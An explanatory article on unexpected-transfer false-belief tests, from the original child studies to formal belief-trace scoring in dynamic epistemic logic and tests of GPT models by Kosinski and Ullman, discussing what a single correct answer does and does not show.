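# Unexpected-transfer tests of false-belief reasoning in language models, and the limits of scoring a single answer

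## The unexpected-transfer task and what it was designed to show

The unexpected-transfer task is a short test of whether someone can work out what another person believes when that belief is wrong. A character puts an object in one place and leaves. Someone else moves the object, the character comes back, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Psychologists introduced the task in 1983 for children between about three and nine. It became the standard measure of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, wishes and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour.

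Researchers have since given the task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by presenting the story as text and checking the reply. Recent models routinely pass the classic version, but researchers disagree about what this shows. Psychologists had already had a similar debate about children for decades, because a child can reach the right answer in more than one way.

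### The Sally-Anne story

In the best-known version, the experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

The correct answer is the basket. Sally did not see Anne move the marble and nobody told her, so she still believes it is where she left it. The child, who watched everything, knows the marble is in the box and has to set that knowledge aside.

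The test only works because the correct answer differs from the marble's real location. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why in 1978, in a comment on experiments with chimpanzees. The animals could often predict what a person would do next, for instance that someone reaching for bananas hung from the ceiling would fetch a box to stand on. As *True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) recounts, this apparent mind-reading might have been simply an association between familiar actions and familiar outcomes. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives a simpler case. An observer who knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees somebody searching for food may expect that person to try the basket just because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what the person thinks. A child who tracks Sally's belief and a child who tracks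 only the marble would both say "basket" if Anne left the marble alone, but they give different answers once she moves it to the box.

### The two founding experiments

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based the first such test for children on Dennett's reasoning. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one kitchen cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is gone. Each child followed two sketches of this kind and had to point to where the main character would look. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original location both times, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

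Forgetting could not explain most of the errors. When four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they failed to remember the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. To check whether correct answers would hold up under a further question, Wimmer and Perner continued the sketches by telling the child that the main character now wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. A character who is wrong about the location and tries to lie will point the rival to where the object really is. Children who had answered the first question correctly worked this out 85% of the time, whatever their age, so they were probably not just guessing between two cupboards.

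In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the procedure for use with autistic children and introduced the characters Sally and Anne. They tested 20 children with autism, 14 with Down syndrome and 27 with no diagnosis. Besides asking where Sally would look for her marble, they asked each child which doll was which, where the marble really was (the reality question) and where it had been at the beginning (the memory question). All the children answered these control questions correctly, so a wrong answer about Sally could not come from having lost track of the marble. Of the children without a diagnosis, 23 of 27 (85%) said that Sally would look in the basket, as did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%) but only 4 of the 20 with autism (20%). Since the children with Down syndrome did so well, a general learning disability could not account for the autistic children's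 difficulty.

### Orders of belief, information access and related stories

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, because "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" contains one attribution. A second-order belief nests one attribution inside another, as in "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket." Anne can be wrong about what Sally thinks. If Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket.

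The change in that example was to information access, meaning which characters saw, heard or were told a given fact. Psychologists were studying this as a topic of its own by 1988, when Wimmer, Hogrefe and Sodian published a chapter on how children come to understand "informational accesses" as the origins of knowledge and belief (listed in the University of Salzburg's *Heinz Wimmer*). To follow an unexpected-transfer story, a reader mostly has to work out who had access to what, and then recognise that a belief, once formed, stays with a character until something changes it.

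A true-belief control is a matched version of the story in which the character knows where the object is. For example, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble. The dolls, the containers and the move are the same, but the correct answer changes from the basket to the box. Psychologists first used such controls with children under four, to check that a child who failed the false-belief story could follow a story with the same structure.

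*Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) describes the unexpected-transfer task alongside a related one, the unexpected-contents task. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties box and asks what is inside. The child says Smarties, and the experimenter opens the box to reveal a pencil. The experimenter then closes the box and asks what a newcomer who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. The false belief comes from a misleading label rather than from an event the character missed. Young children tend to answer "a pencil". In a further variant, they even say that they themselves had expected a pencil before the box was opened.

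### Bloom and German's case against the task

By 2000, hundreds of articles and chapters had dealt with false-belief tasks, and many psychologists read the results as evidence that children come to understand belief at about four. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued that the task could not support that conclusion, because a child needs more than theory of mind to pass it and can have a theory of mind and still fail.

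Bloom and German supported their claim that passing takes other abilities by first listing what a child has to do. The child must follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Any false-belief question also requires the child to override a sensible habit of prediction, because beliefs are usually true and people usually go where the things they want are. Three-year-olds also fail tasks with a similar structure that involve no false belief. In the false-photograph task, someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. In the screens task, the experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the scene behind a screen, and then moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen.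 Three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where the marble behind the screen is, although the question isn't about anyone's mind. Older autistic children pass both tasks but still fail Sally-Anne, so their difficulty does seem to be with belief. The same can't be inferred for ordinary three-year-olds, who fail all three.

Bloom and German cited an experiment by Daniela O'Neill with two-year-olds as evidence that children can have a theory of mind and still fail the task. An experimenter put an attractive toy on a high shelf while the child's parent was either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured to its place more often if the parent had not seen where it went. So two-year-olds adjust to what another person knows long before they can pass the Sally-Anne task. Bloom and German added that three-year-olds and older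 autistic children both fail the test but differ in nearly every social ability it is supposed to reflect.

Defenders of the standard reading had an answer to the point about extra demands in a later meta-analysis of 178 false-belief studies, which Hedger and Fabricius summarise. It found that half of children pass at three years and eight months. Researchers had tried many ways of making the task easier, and some helped, but none brought children of three years and five months up to chance. We would expect this if the youngest children lack the concept of a false belief and are not just overloaded.

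Bloom and German did not want to abolish the task. They thought that failing it means little but passing it is informative, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. Later findings cast doubt on whether passing is informative either.

### Children who pass the false-belief story and fail the true-belief one

For a long time, few researchers gave true-belief controls to children old enough to pass the false-belief version, because the controls seemed too easy. Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010) did so in three studies with 188 participants, reported in *True or False*, and found a U-shaped pattern. Three-year-olds passed the true-belief stories, four- and five-year-olds tended to fail them, and older children passed again. In one story, Maxi's mother takes the chocolate out while he is away, thinks about moving it, and puts it back where it was. Maxi's belief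 is still true, yet many children who passed the false-belief story said he would look in the empty cupboard.

Fabricius and his co-workers had predicted this. On their account, children of four and five follow a two-step rule instead of working out what the character believes: someone who does not see a thing does not know about it, and someone who does not know will get it wrong. When Maxi comes back, he cannot see the chocolate, so by this rule he will go to the wrong cupboard. The story has only two cupboards, so the wrong one is also the one where he left his chocolate, and the child passes. In the true-belief story, a child using the same rule again predicts that Maxi will go to the wrong cupboard, and fails.

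A third container should show the difference, because the rule gives no reason to prefer one empty place over another. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, young children the group tested with three boxes split evenly between the two empty ones. This evidence is shaky, because Perner and a colleague ran a simpler three-place version in 2003 and concluded that it refuted the account, and Fabricius and colleagues themselves report that small changes in procedure shift the results widely.

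There is also a serious alternative to this account. In *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017), the character returned before the object moved and watched the whole transfer, so the seeing rule would have given the correct answer. Children of four, five and six still scored below chance. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy attribute the errors to the question. Everyone present knows where the object is and knows that the character knows, so a child old enough to wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious may suspect a trick. When the experimenters added a second character who had missed the move, which gave the adult a reason to ask, children from the age of four answered correctly about both characters.

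Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. Among those who had passed a standard false-belief story, only 20% of answers were correct in the plain true-belief version. The failures disappeared when the experimenters removed the features that were supposed to trigger the seeing rule, and also when they kept those features but added a contrasting character. Fabricius replied in 2026 that this last result came from the older children and that the four-year-olds had only guessed. In October, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) answered in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that his count included children who had failed the initial false-belief story. Without them, every age group was at least 75% correct. They concede that they had not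 planned this analysis, and that children who understand belief may still fall back on the seeing rule at times.

The evidence now favours the view that four-year-olds can attribute beliefs. For test design, the method matters more than that conclusion, and the two camps largely agree on the method. A researcher can expose a shortcut by pairing stories so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer in at least one of them. Which shortcuts this reveals depends on the controls the researcher chooses.

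| How the reader answers | Object moves while the character is away | Character watches the move and stays | Character watches the move, leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object's real location | wrong | right | right |
| Names the object's first location | right | wrong | wrong |
| Assumes that whoever cannot see the object will be wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Works out the character's belief | right | right | right |

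The ordinary control, in which the character stays and watches, identifies a reader who always names the same kind of place, but not one who follows the seeing rule. Identifying that reader requires a story in which the character leaves after learning the truth and then comes back.

### From dolls to text

The format suits language models well. The story takes a few sentences, a researcher can cheaply produce and run thousands of versions, and a program can mark the reply by looking for one word, "basket" or "box". But the task is also among the most widely published in psychology, and a model, unlike a three-year-old, may have met the story and its solution many times in its training text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a related problem that they call "training away", in which developers update a model on the items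 it failed, raising its score without changing how it solves the problem. They compare this to a program that "learns" multiplication by adding each problem it gets wrong to a table of answers. To guard against this, they recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed after release. Moving the scene from dolls to text also changes the task. A child watching a puppet show decides what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that the writer had some reason for mentioning each detail, so the wording can hint at an answer.

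## Working out every belief after every event, and what a final answer leaves out

A test story usually ends with one question, and the reply concerns one character's belief at one moment. By then the story has settled many other beliefs as well. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, argue that a language model shows real theory of mind only if it gets the whole sequence of beliefs right, from the first event to the last. They use a short story with three characters:

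1. John, Mary and Alice are in the kitchen.
2. John puts the chocolate in the drawer.
3. John leaves the kitchen.
4. Mary moves the chocolate to the table.

A belief state is what every character believes, at one point in the story, about the world and about each other's beliefs. A belief trace is the sequence of belief states from the first event to the last. The table gives the trace for the kitchen story, up to second-order beliefs.

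| | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 | After event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chocolate is | not yet mentioned | drawer | drawer | table |
| John thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Mary thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | table |
| Alice thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | table |
| Mary thinks John thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Alice thinks John thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | drawer |
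| John thinks Mary thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| John thinks Alice thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Mary thinks Alice thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | table |
| Alice thinks Mary thinks | no belief | drawer | drawer | table |

Everyone sees John put the chocolate in the drawer, and everyone sees the others watching. John then leaves, which changes nobody's belief about the chocolate but means he doesn't see Mary move it. Her move changes four of the nine beliefs: her own, Alice's, and what each thinks the other believes. The usual test question, where John thinks the chocolate is, checks only one cell in the last column.

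The table could continue to higher orders of belief. Three characters have three first-order beliefs about the chocolate's location, six second-order beliefs and twelve third-order ones, and the number doubles with each further order. Nobody can list them all, so researchers who want a complete answer key need a more compact way to write down a belief state.

### The kitchen story in dynamic epistemic logic

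Dynamic epistemic logic is a mathematical system for calculating how events change what several people believe. Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced its central operation, the product update, in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains the operation in detail. In the version Wu and colleagues use, events can also change physical facts, such as where the chocolate is.

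The kitchen story needs two basic statements, *drawer* for "the chocolate is in the drawer" and *table* for "the chocolate is on the table". B(John) *drawer* means that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer, and B(Mary) B(John) *drawer* means that Mary believes that John believes it.

A **possible world** is one complete way things could be, in which every basic statement is either true or false. W is the set of worlds under consideration, and V specifies which statements are true in each world. One of these worlds is the actual one.

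**Accessibility relations.** Each character has a set of arrows between worlds, written R(John), R(Mary) and R(Alice). If John has an arrow from world w to world v, then in w he considers v possible. He believes a statement if it is true in every world he considers possible:

w ⊨ B(John) φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every v with (w, v) in R(John)

Here φ is any statement, and w ⊨ φ means that φ is true in w. John falsely believes φ when φ is false in the actual world but true in every world his arrows lead to from there. The standard rules for knowledge, known as S5, do not allow this, because they give every world an arrow back to itself. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) therefore uses a weaker set, KD45, which keeps each character's beliefs consistent but lets them be wrong.

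After event 3, the kitchen story needs only one world, w, in which *drawer* is true. Each character has a single arrow, from w back to w. So all three believe the chocolate is in the drawer, believe that the others believe it, and so on without limit.

**Event models.** An event model represents what happened together with what each character thinks happened. It has four parts, (E, Q, pre, post). E is a set of candidate events, and Q gives each character arrows between them, which work like the arrows between worlds. For each candidate, pre states what must be true for it to occur, and post states what it changes. Mary's move needs two candidates:

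- m: Mary moves the chocolate. It has no precondition, and it makes *table* true and *drawer* false.
- n: nothing happens. It has no precondition and changes nothing.

The actual event is m. Mary and Alice see it, so their arrows go from m to m. John's arrow goes from m to n, because as far as he knows, nothing has happened. All three also have arrows from n to n.

**Product update.** This operation combines the old belief state with the event model to produce the new belief state.

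- Worlds: pair each old world with each candidate event that could occur in it. In symbols, W′ is the set of all pairs (w, e) with w ⊨ pre(e).
- Arrows: a character has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if they had one from w to v and also one from e to f.
- Facts: a statement is true in (w, e) if e makes it true, or if it was true in w and e does not make it false.

For Mary's move, combining the one old world, w, with the two candidate events, m and n, gives two new worlds. The chocolate is on the table in (w, m), which is the actual world, and still in the drawer in (w, n). Mary has arrows from w to w and from m to m, so she gets an arrow from (w, m) to itself, and so does Alice. John has arrows from w to w and from m to n, so his new arrow runs from (w, m) to (w, n). Everyone's arrows from (w, n) lead back to (w, n).

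Looking up a belief means starting in the actual world and following the arrows in the order of the names. John's arrow leads to (w, n), so he thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. For "Mary thinks John thinks", Mary's arrow stays at (w, m) and John's then leads to (w, n), so the answer is the drawer. For "Alice thinks Mary thinks", both arrows stay at (w, m), so the answer is the table.

These two worlds are enough to answer a belief question of any order. No arrow leads out of (w, n), so the answer is "drawer" whenever John's name appears in the chain and "table" otherwise. A reader could use this shortcut to answer every belief question about the end of this story correctly without working out what anyone believes.

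### Earlier logical treatments and the problem of who sees what

Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the same method to the Sally-Anne story and noticed a flaw. The event model for Anne's move already includes the fact that Sally does not see it. If we delete the step in which Sally leaves the room, the calculation still gives her a false belief, even though she is now present for the move. The right answer to the original story therefore came partly from the person who wrote the event model.

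Bolander fixed this by adding statements such as "Sally sees Anne" to the worlds and making the arrows between candidate events depend on them. In the kitchen story, John's arrow would go from m to m if he sees Mary and from m to n if he does not, so the same event model works whether or not he is in the room. Event 3 belongs in the trace, even though the table's columns for events 2 and 3 are identical, because John's departure changes who sees whom, which determines how the next event affects his beliefs. A list of believed locations is therefore not enough to calculate the next belief state.

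The repair matters more in stories with second-order false beliefs. In Bolander's other example, John secretly watches Mary's move through the window, as Sally watched Anne's in the earlier variant, so Mary is wrong about what he believes. The rule about John's name fails here because John himself no longer thinks "drawer". An ordinary event model of Mary's move needs three candidate events, and its writer has to encode the final pattern of beliefs in it. Bolander's version needs only the same two candidates as before. An ordinary event model that covers every combination of watchers needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 candidate events for n characters, which is 5 for three characters and 513 for ten.

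Other researchers had already formalised false-belief tasks in different ways. Bolander (2016), in a talk also titled *Seeing is Believing*, listed six earlier systems, including a virtual character in the online world Second Life and a robot called Leonardo. Three handled only first-order beliefs, and one handled beliefs only up to the second order.

Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, analysed the four best-known second-order tasks and found that all of them rely on a "principle of inertia", by which a belief persists unless its holder gets information to the contrary. They also pointed out that, to work out what Mary thinks John thinks, the reader has to see that Mary herself applies this principle to John. She expects him to go on believing what he believed when he left, because he has seen nothing to change his mind. It is not enough for the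 reader to assume that Mary's belief about what John thinks stays the same.

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) put the method into a humanoid robot. Cameras follow two people as they move coloured cubes between three lidded boxes and enter or leave the room. After each action, the program makes two copies of its current worlds, one for people who saw the action and one for people who did not, and changes the facts only in the copy for those who saw it. Anyone can then ask the robot where one person thinks a cube is, or where one person thinks the other thinks it is. Dissing and Bolander argue that the robot will provably pass any false-belief task of any order, as long as the task uses only supported actions and the cameras do not miss or misread anything.

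### Three things called step-level checking

The robot's program stores its belief state in a form its designers can read. A language model has no such record, so researchers need another way to check its intermediate beliefs. "Step-level" can refer to three things, only two of which involve a model's output.

One is a set of labels for the belief states in the story, such as "after event 4, Alice thinks John thinks: drawer". A program can calculate these labels from the story alone. They are an answer key, so they provide information about a language model only when someone compares them with its output.

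Another is a set of labels on a model's written reasoning. Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples and had GPT-4o-mini reason through them one event at a time. They then marked each written step correct or incorrect by comparing it with the calculated trace, and used the marks to train a second model to choose between pieces of reasoning. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to repeat each line of the story, explain its effect on beliefs, and state the belief that the final question is about. This reasoning follows only one row of the kitchen table. If the question is where John thinks the chocolate is, the correct steps are "no belief, drawer, drawer, drawer", which give no evidence of how the model understands Mary or Alice. The written steps may also differ from the process inside the network that produced the answer.

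Researchers can also stop the story after each event and question the model. This method does not depend on how the model writes out its reasoning, but each reply is a final answer to a shorter story. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model can consult its earlier replies, which makes the task easier than reading straight through. A new conversation for each question avoids that problem, but a correct reply after event 3 does not prove that the model forms the same belief at that point when it reads the whole story.

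### The argument against final-answer scoring

Wu and colleagues' case for checking intermediate steps comes down to this argument:

1. Final-answer scoring records only whether the reply matches the correct one.
2. A model can reach the correct reply by guessing or by a faulty method.
3. So a correct reply does not show which method the model used.
4. A conclusion is justified only if a reliable method produced it.
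5. To judge whether a method is reliable, we have to check each intermediate step.
6. So only a fully correct belief trace shows that a model is reasoning about beliefs.

The kitchen story supports the first half of this argument. Suppose we use two faulty procedures, or trackers, to follow it. The first-place tracker stores the first location mentioned and gives that as everyone's belief. The shared-record tracker keeps one record for the whole group and updates it only when every character has seen or heard about a change. Asked after event 4 where John thinks the chocolate is, both correctly answer "drawer".

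In a fifth event, Mary and Alice find John in the garden, and Mary tells him that she has moved the chocolate to the table. If John believes her, all three now think it is there.

| | John's belief after event 4 | Mary's belief after event 4 | John's belief after event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | drawer | table | table |
| First-place tracker | drawer | drawer (wrong) | drawer (wrong) |
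| Shared-record tracker | drawer | drawer (wrong) | table |

After the fifth event, the first-place tracker is wrong about John's belief. The shared-record tracker is still right about it, because everybody has now heard the news. To detect that tracker's error, a researcher has to ask about Mary or Alice after event 4. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a model that correctly predicts where a character will look but gets one of his second-order beliefs wrong.

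But the example also counts against Wu and colleagues' conclusion, because checking more steps helps little if the belief being checked never changes. Over the first four events, both trackers get every step of John's row right, so labels on reasoning about John would not reveal the flaw in either. A further event revealed the flaw in one, and a question about a different character revealed it in the other.

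### What process reliabilism supports

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that justification depends on a reliable method, a theory now generally called process reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified on this view if the process that caused it produces mostly true beliefs. In the entry's example, Arthur has good grounds for believing two things that together imply a third. If he comes to believe the third through wishful thinking, or through muddled reasoning that happens to reach the right conclusion, he is still not justified. This example fits Wu and colleagues' worry about lucky answers well.

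Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to inspect the steps, because it judges a general process by how often it leads to true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that he broke with a long tradition that counted a belief as justified only if its holder could give reasons for it. People with good eyesight have justified beliefs about what is in front of them, although few could describe how vision works. By the same standard, a model that answers correctly across a wide enough range of stories is using a reliable process, whether or not it can write out correct steps. For Goldman, the proportion of true beliefs has to be well above half but can be below 100%, whereas Wu and colleagues want the entire trace to be correct.

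Goldman's rule for inference gives Wu and colleagues more support. If someone infers a conclusion from earlier beliefs, the conclusion is justified only if those beliefs were justified too. So if a model's answer about John really depends on an earlier statement about what John saw, it makes sense to ask where that statement came from. But the rule requires only that the earlier beliefs be justified, and a justified belief can be false. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's earlier reliabilist account of knowledge, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, did require any intermediate beliefs to be true, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' standard.

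Reliabilism also has a well-known difficulty that applies to testing. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman argue that the theory has to specify which process it is judging. When a model answers "drawer", we could describe the process as answering questions about beliefs, answering questions about short stories with three characters, or repeating the first location in the text. Each description covers a different range of cases, so the success rates may differ. A researcher faces the same choice when deciding which stories to include in a test. Labelling the steps does not remove this choice, because the researcher still has to decide which stories the steps come from.

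### Comparing trace scores with answer scores

Requiring a fully correct trace makes scores fall quickly as stories get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of a fully correct trace over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By comparison, a random guess between two containers at the end of the story is right 50% of the time.

So a model that tracks beliefs fairly accurately can score lower on full traces than a coin flip scores on final answers. The two percentages are not comparable, because flipping a coin for all 20 steps would produce a correct trace about once in a million attempts. A model would need about 99.5% accuracy per step for 90% of its 20-step traces to be fully correct.

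In practice the steps are not independent, because beliefs carry over. A model that wrongly notes that John saw the move will probably repeat the mistake at every later step. Many steps are also very easy because nothing relevant happens. In the 16-event worked example in Wu and colleagues' prompt, the belief in question changes only once after the object has a location. An average of 95% per step could mean that no trace is fully correct, if every 20-step trace contains exactly one error, or that 95% of traces are fully correct, if all the errors fall in a few traces that are wrong from start to finish. A study should therefore report both the average per step and the share of traces that are fully correct.

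### Whether varied final answers are enough

A critic of step-level labels can reply that correct answers across well-chosen variants are strong evidence, even if a single correct answer is weak. Someone guessing between two containers would get ten stories in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. Well-matched stories can also rule out particular shortcuts, as the true-belief controls did with children. Final questions are enough to catch both faulty trackers if one version of the story ends with John hearing the news and another asks about Mary. A researcher can turn any cell in the kitchen story's table into a final question by ending the story at that point.

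The critic can add that some sound methods never produce a full trace. To find out what John thinks, a reader can go back to the last thing John saw or heard about the chocolate and ignore everything else. In simple stories where John believes what he is told, this always gives the right first-order answer without considering what Alice thinks. It would be odd to say that such a reader isn't reasoning about John's belief. Bolander set aside whether his formalisation matches how people solve these tasks, because he wanted a reasoning method for machines. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* goes further and questions whether epistemic logic can describe real people's reasoning about other minds at all, given how much it idealises them. The logic gives correct answers, but a model may have another legitimate way of reaching them.

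This objection refutes the claim that only a full trace can show reasoning about beliefs. Final answers to varied questions measure reliability directly, and they are enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model can answer such questions. Step-level labels are more useful for finding out why it fails. If a model is wrong about John after event 5, its written steps may show whether it left out his departure, treated him as having seen the move, or left out what Mary told him. The steps can also reveal errors that cancel out, as when a model writes that John saw the move and then switches back to "drawer" for no reason.

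### Labels depend on assumed rules

Wu and colleagues describe their labels as free of noise because a formal system generates them. That is true only if we accept the system's rules, which a short story rarely states. The beliefs listed for the kitchen story are correct only if everyone present sees what happens, but Alice might have been looking in the fridge. Mary must also have noticed John leave. If she didn't, she would think that he saw the move, and the entry for "Mary thinks John thinks" would change to "table" while John's own belief stayed the same. The principle of inertia is another assumption, since John might forget where he put the chocolate or know that Mary always tidies it onto the table. If he walked back into the kitchen, he would probably see the chocolate, because the table doesn't hide it as Anne's box would.

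The fifth event needs a rule beyond the product update. After Mary's move, the only world John considers possible is one in which the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary's news has the precondition that the chocolate is on the table, so the update removes that world and leaves John with none. By definition, he believes whatever is true in every world he considers possible. With no such worlds, he believes every statement, including both that the chocolate is on the table and that it is in the drawer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general limitation of the basic system whenever news contradicts a belief. The usual solution is a plausibility model, which ranks worlds from more to less likely, so that John can fall back on one he had thought unlikely. Bolander likewise said that his framework would need such models to deal with lies and the correction of false beliefs.

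Wu and colleagues' prompt uses simpler rules for what characters tell each other. A speaker expects to be believed, and a listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did. Some results are debatable. In the worked example, Chloe leaves a room before Liam does. Liam later claims in front of everyone that some celery is in a white bathtub. By these rules, Chloe believes him and Liam expects her to. Owen hears the claim too, so we might expect him to think that Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is in the white bathtub. The worked answer is "green bucket", the last place Chloe saw the celery, on the grounds that public speech affects only first- and second-order beliefs. A model that answered "white bathtub" would be marked wrong for a reasonable inference. Stating the rules in the prompt makes the scoring fairer, but the test then also measures how well a model follows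 unfamiliar instructions.

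## Hand-written stories, matched controls and small alterations

Correct answers to varied final questions are good evidence that a model tracks beliefs if the variations rule out the obvious shortcuts. Researchers first tested language models this way with short hand-written stories, mostly in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the leading models. The scores from those tests are now of historical interest, but later studies use the same designs, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret a failure.

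### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested eleven models on forty new tasks, half of them unexpected-transfer stories and half unexpected-contents stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks in August 2021. The models' training data ended by September 2021, so it is unlikely to have included these exact stories.

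In one of the transfer tasks, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes it and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model completes each of two sentences without access to its answer to the other. "The cat jumps out of the" tests whether it has followed the story, and "John will look for the cat in the" tests whether it has worked out John's belief.

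Each task also has three true-belief controls, which change the story as little as possible:

- Character present: John watches Mark move the cat before they both go to work, and comes home later.
- Character informed: Mark phones John to tell him that the cat is now in the box, and John believes him.
- No transfer: Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back.

The table shows how three shortcuts would do on the belief question.

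| Version | Correct answer | Always name the first location | Always name the real location | Assume that whoever cannot see the cat will be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat moved while John is away | basket | basket | box (wrong) | basket |
| Character present | box | basket (wrong) | box | basket (wrong) |
| Character informed | box | basket (wrong) | box | basket (wrong) |
| No transfer | basket | basket | basket | box (wrong) |

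Each shortcut fails at least one version, including the last, which is the seeing rule from the studies of children.

Kosinski also ran all four versions with the basket and the box swapped, which guards against a different problem. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone moves a fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

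Including the swapped versions, each task has eight stories and sixteen prompts. A model solved the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly. This all-or-nothing scoring was already much stricter than marking one answer at the end of one story.

GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none of the tasks. Among the largest GPT-3 models, the January 2022 version solved 5% and the November 2022 version solved 20%. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, also solved 20%. GPT-4, from June 2023, solved 75% overall, with 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same overall results.

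Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, although studies of children typically score more leniently. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 98% of individual prompts right to solve 75% of the tasks, and a model that got 90% right would solve fewer than one task in five.

The controls greatly lowered the older models' scores. The GPT-3 model from November 2022 solved 60% of the tasks when Kosinski counted only the false-belief stories, but 20% when he added the true-belief controls, which required it to recognise when a character was right. GPT-4 fell less, from 95% on the original stories to 75% after Kosinski revised them and added the controls.

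Kosinski argued that the ability to track mental states may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. He found that models' scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated, and suggested that both depend on a single ability. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because most of the eleven models scored at or near zero on both, and a general improvement in reading comprehension would produce the same correlation.

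He also stopped two of the stories after each sentence and asked the questions again, a form of step-level checking described earlier. In the cat story, GPT-4's probability that John would look in the basket rose to about 100% when John put the cat there, then stayed at that level. A model that tracked John's belief would give these results, but so would one that just stored the first location, because John's belief never changes again.

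The contents story was a better test because its correct answer changes partway through. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". After the first sentence, which mentions only the popcorn, GPT-4 predicted 98.8% of the time that Sam would tell a friend about popcorn. Its prediction began to shift towards chocolate once the label appeared, and chocolate became certain when the story specified that Sam does not look inside.

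### Ullman's alterations

Kosinski had posted an earlier version of the study in February 2023, without the true-belief controls. The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) took two stories from Kosinski's study, both of which GPT-3.5 had passed, and altered each in four ways.

One alteration replaces the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one. John still puts the cat in the chest and leaves, and Mark still moves it to the box. In the original story, nothing John can see on his return contradicts his belief. Now he can see the empty chest and the cat in the box as soon as he enters, so he should look in the box. GPT-3.5 gave "chest" a 94% probability as the place where John thinks the cat is. It made the same kind of error when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the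 containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

The other three alterations to the cat story also produced errors. The correct answer is "box" in every row.

| Alteration | Probability of the wrong place after "thinks" | Probability of the wrong place after "will look" |
|---|---|---|
| Both containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
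| Mark phones John beforehand to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In the altered versions of the popcorn story, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label when she could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore it (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%).

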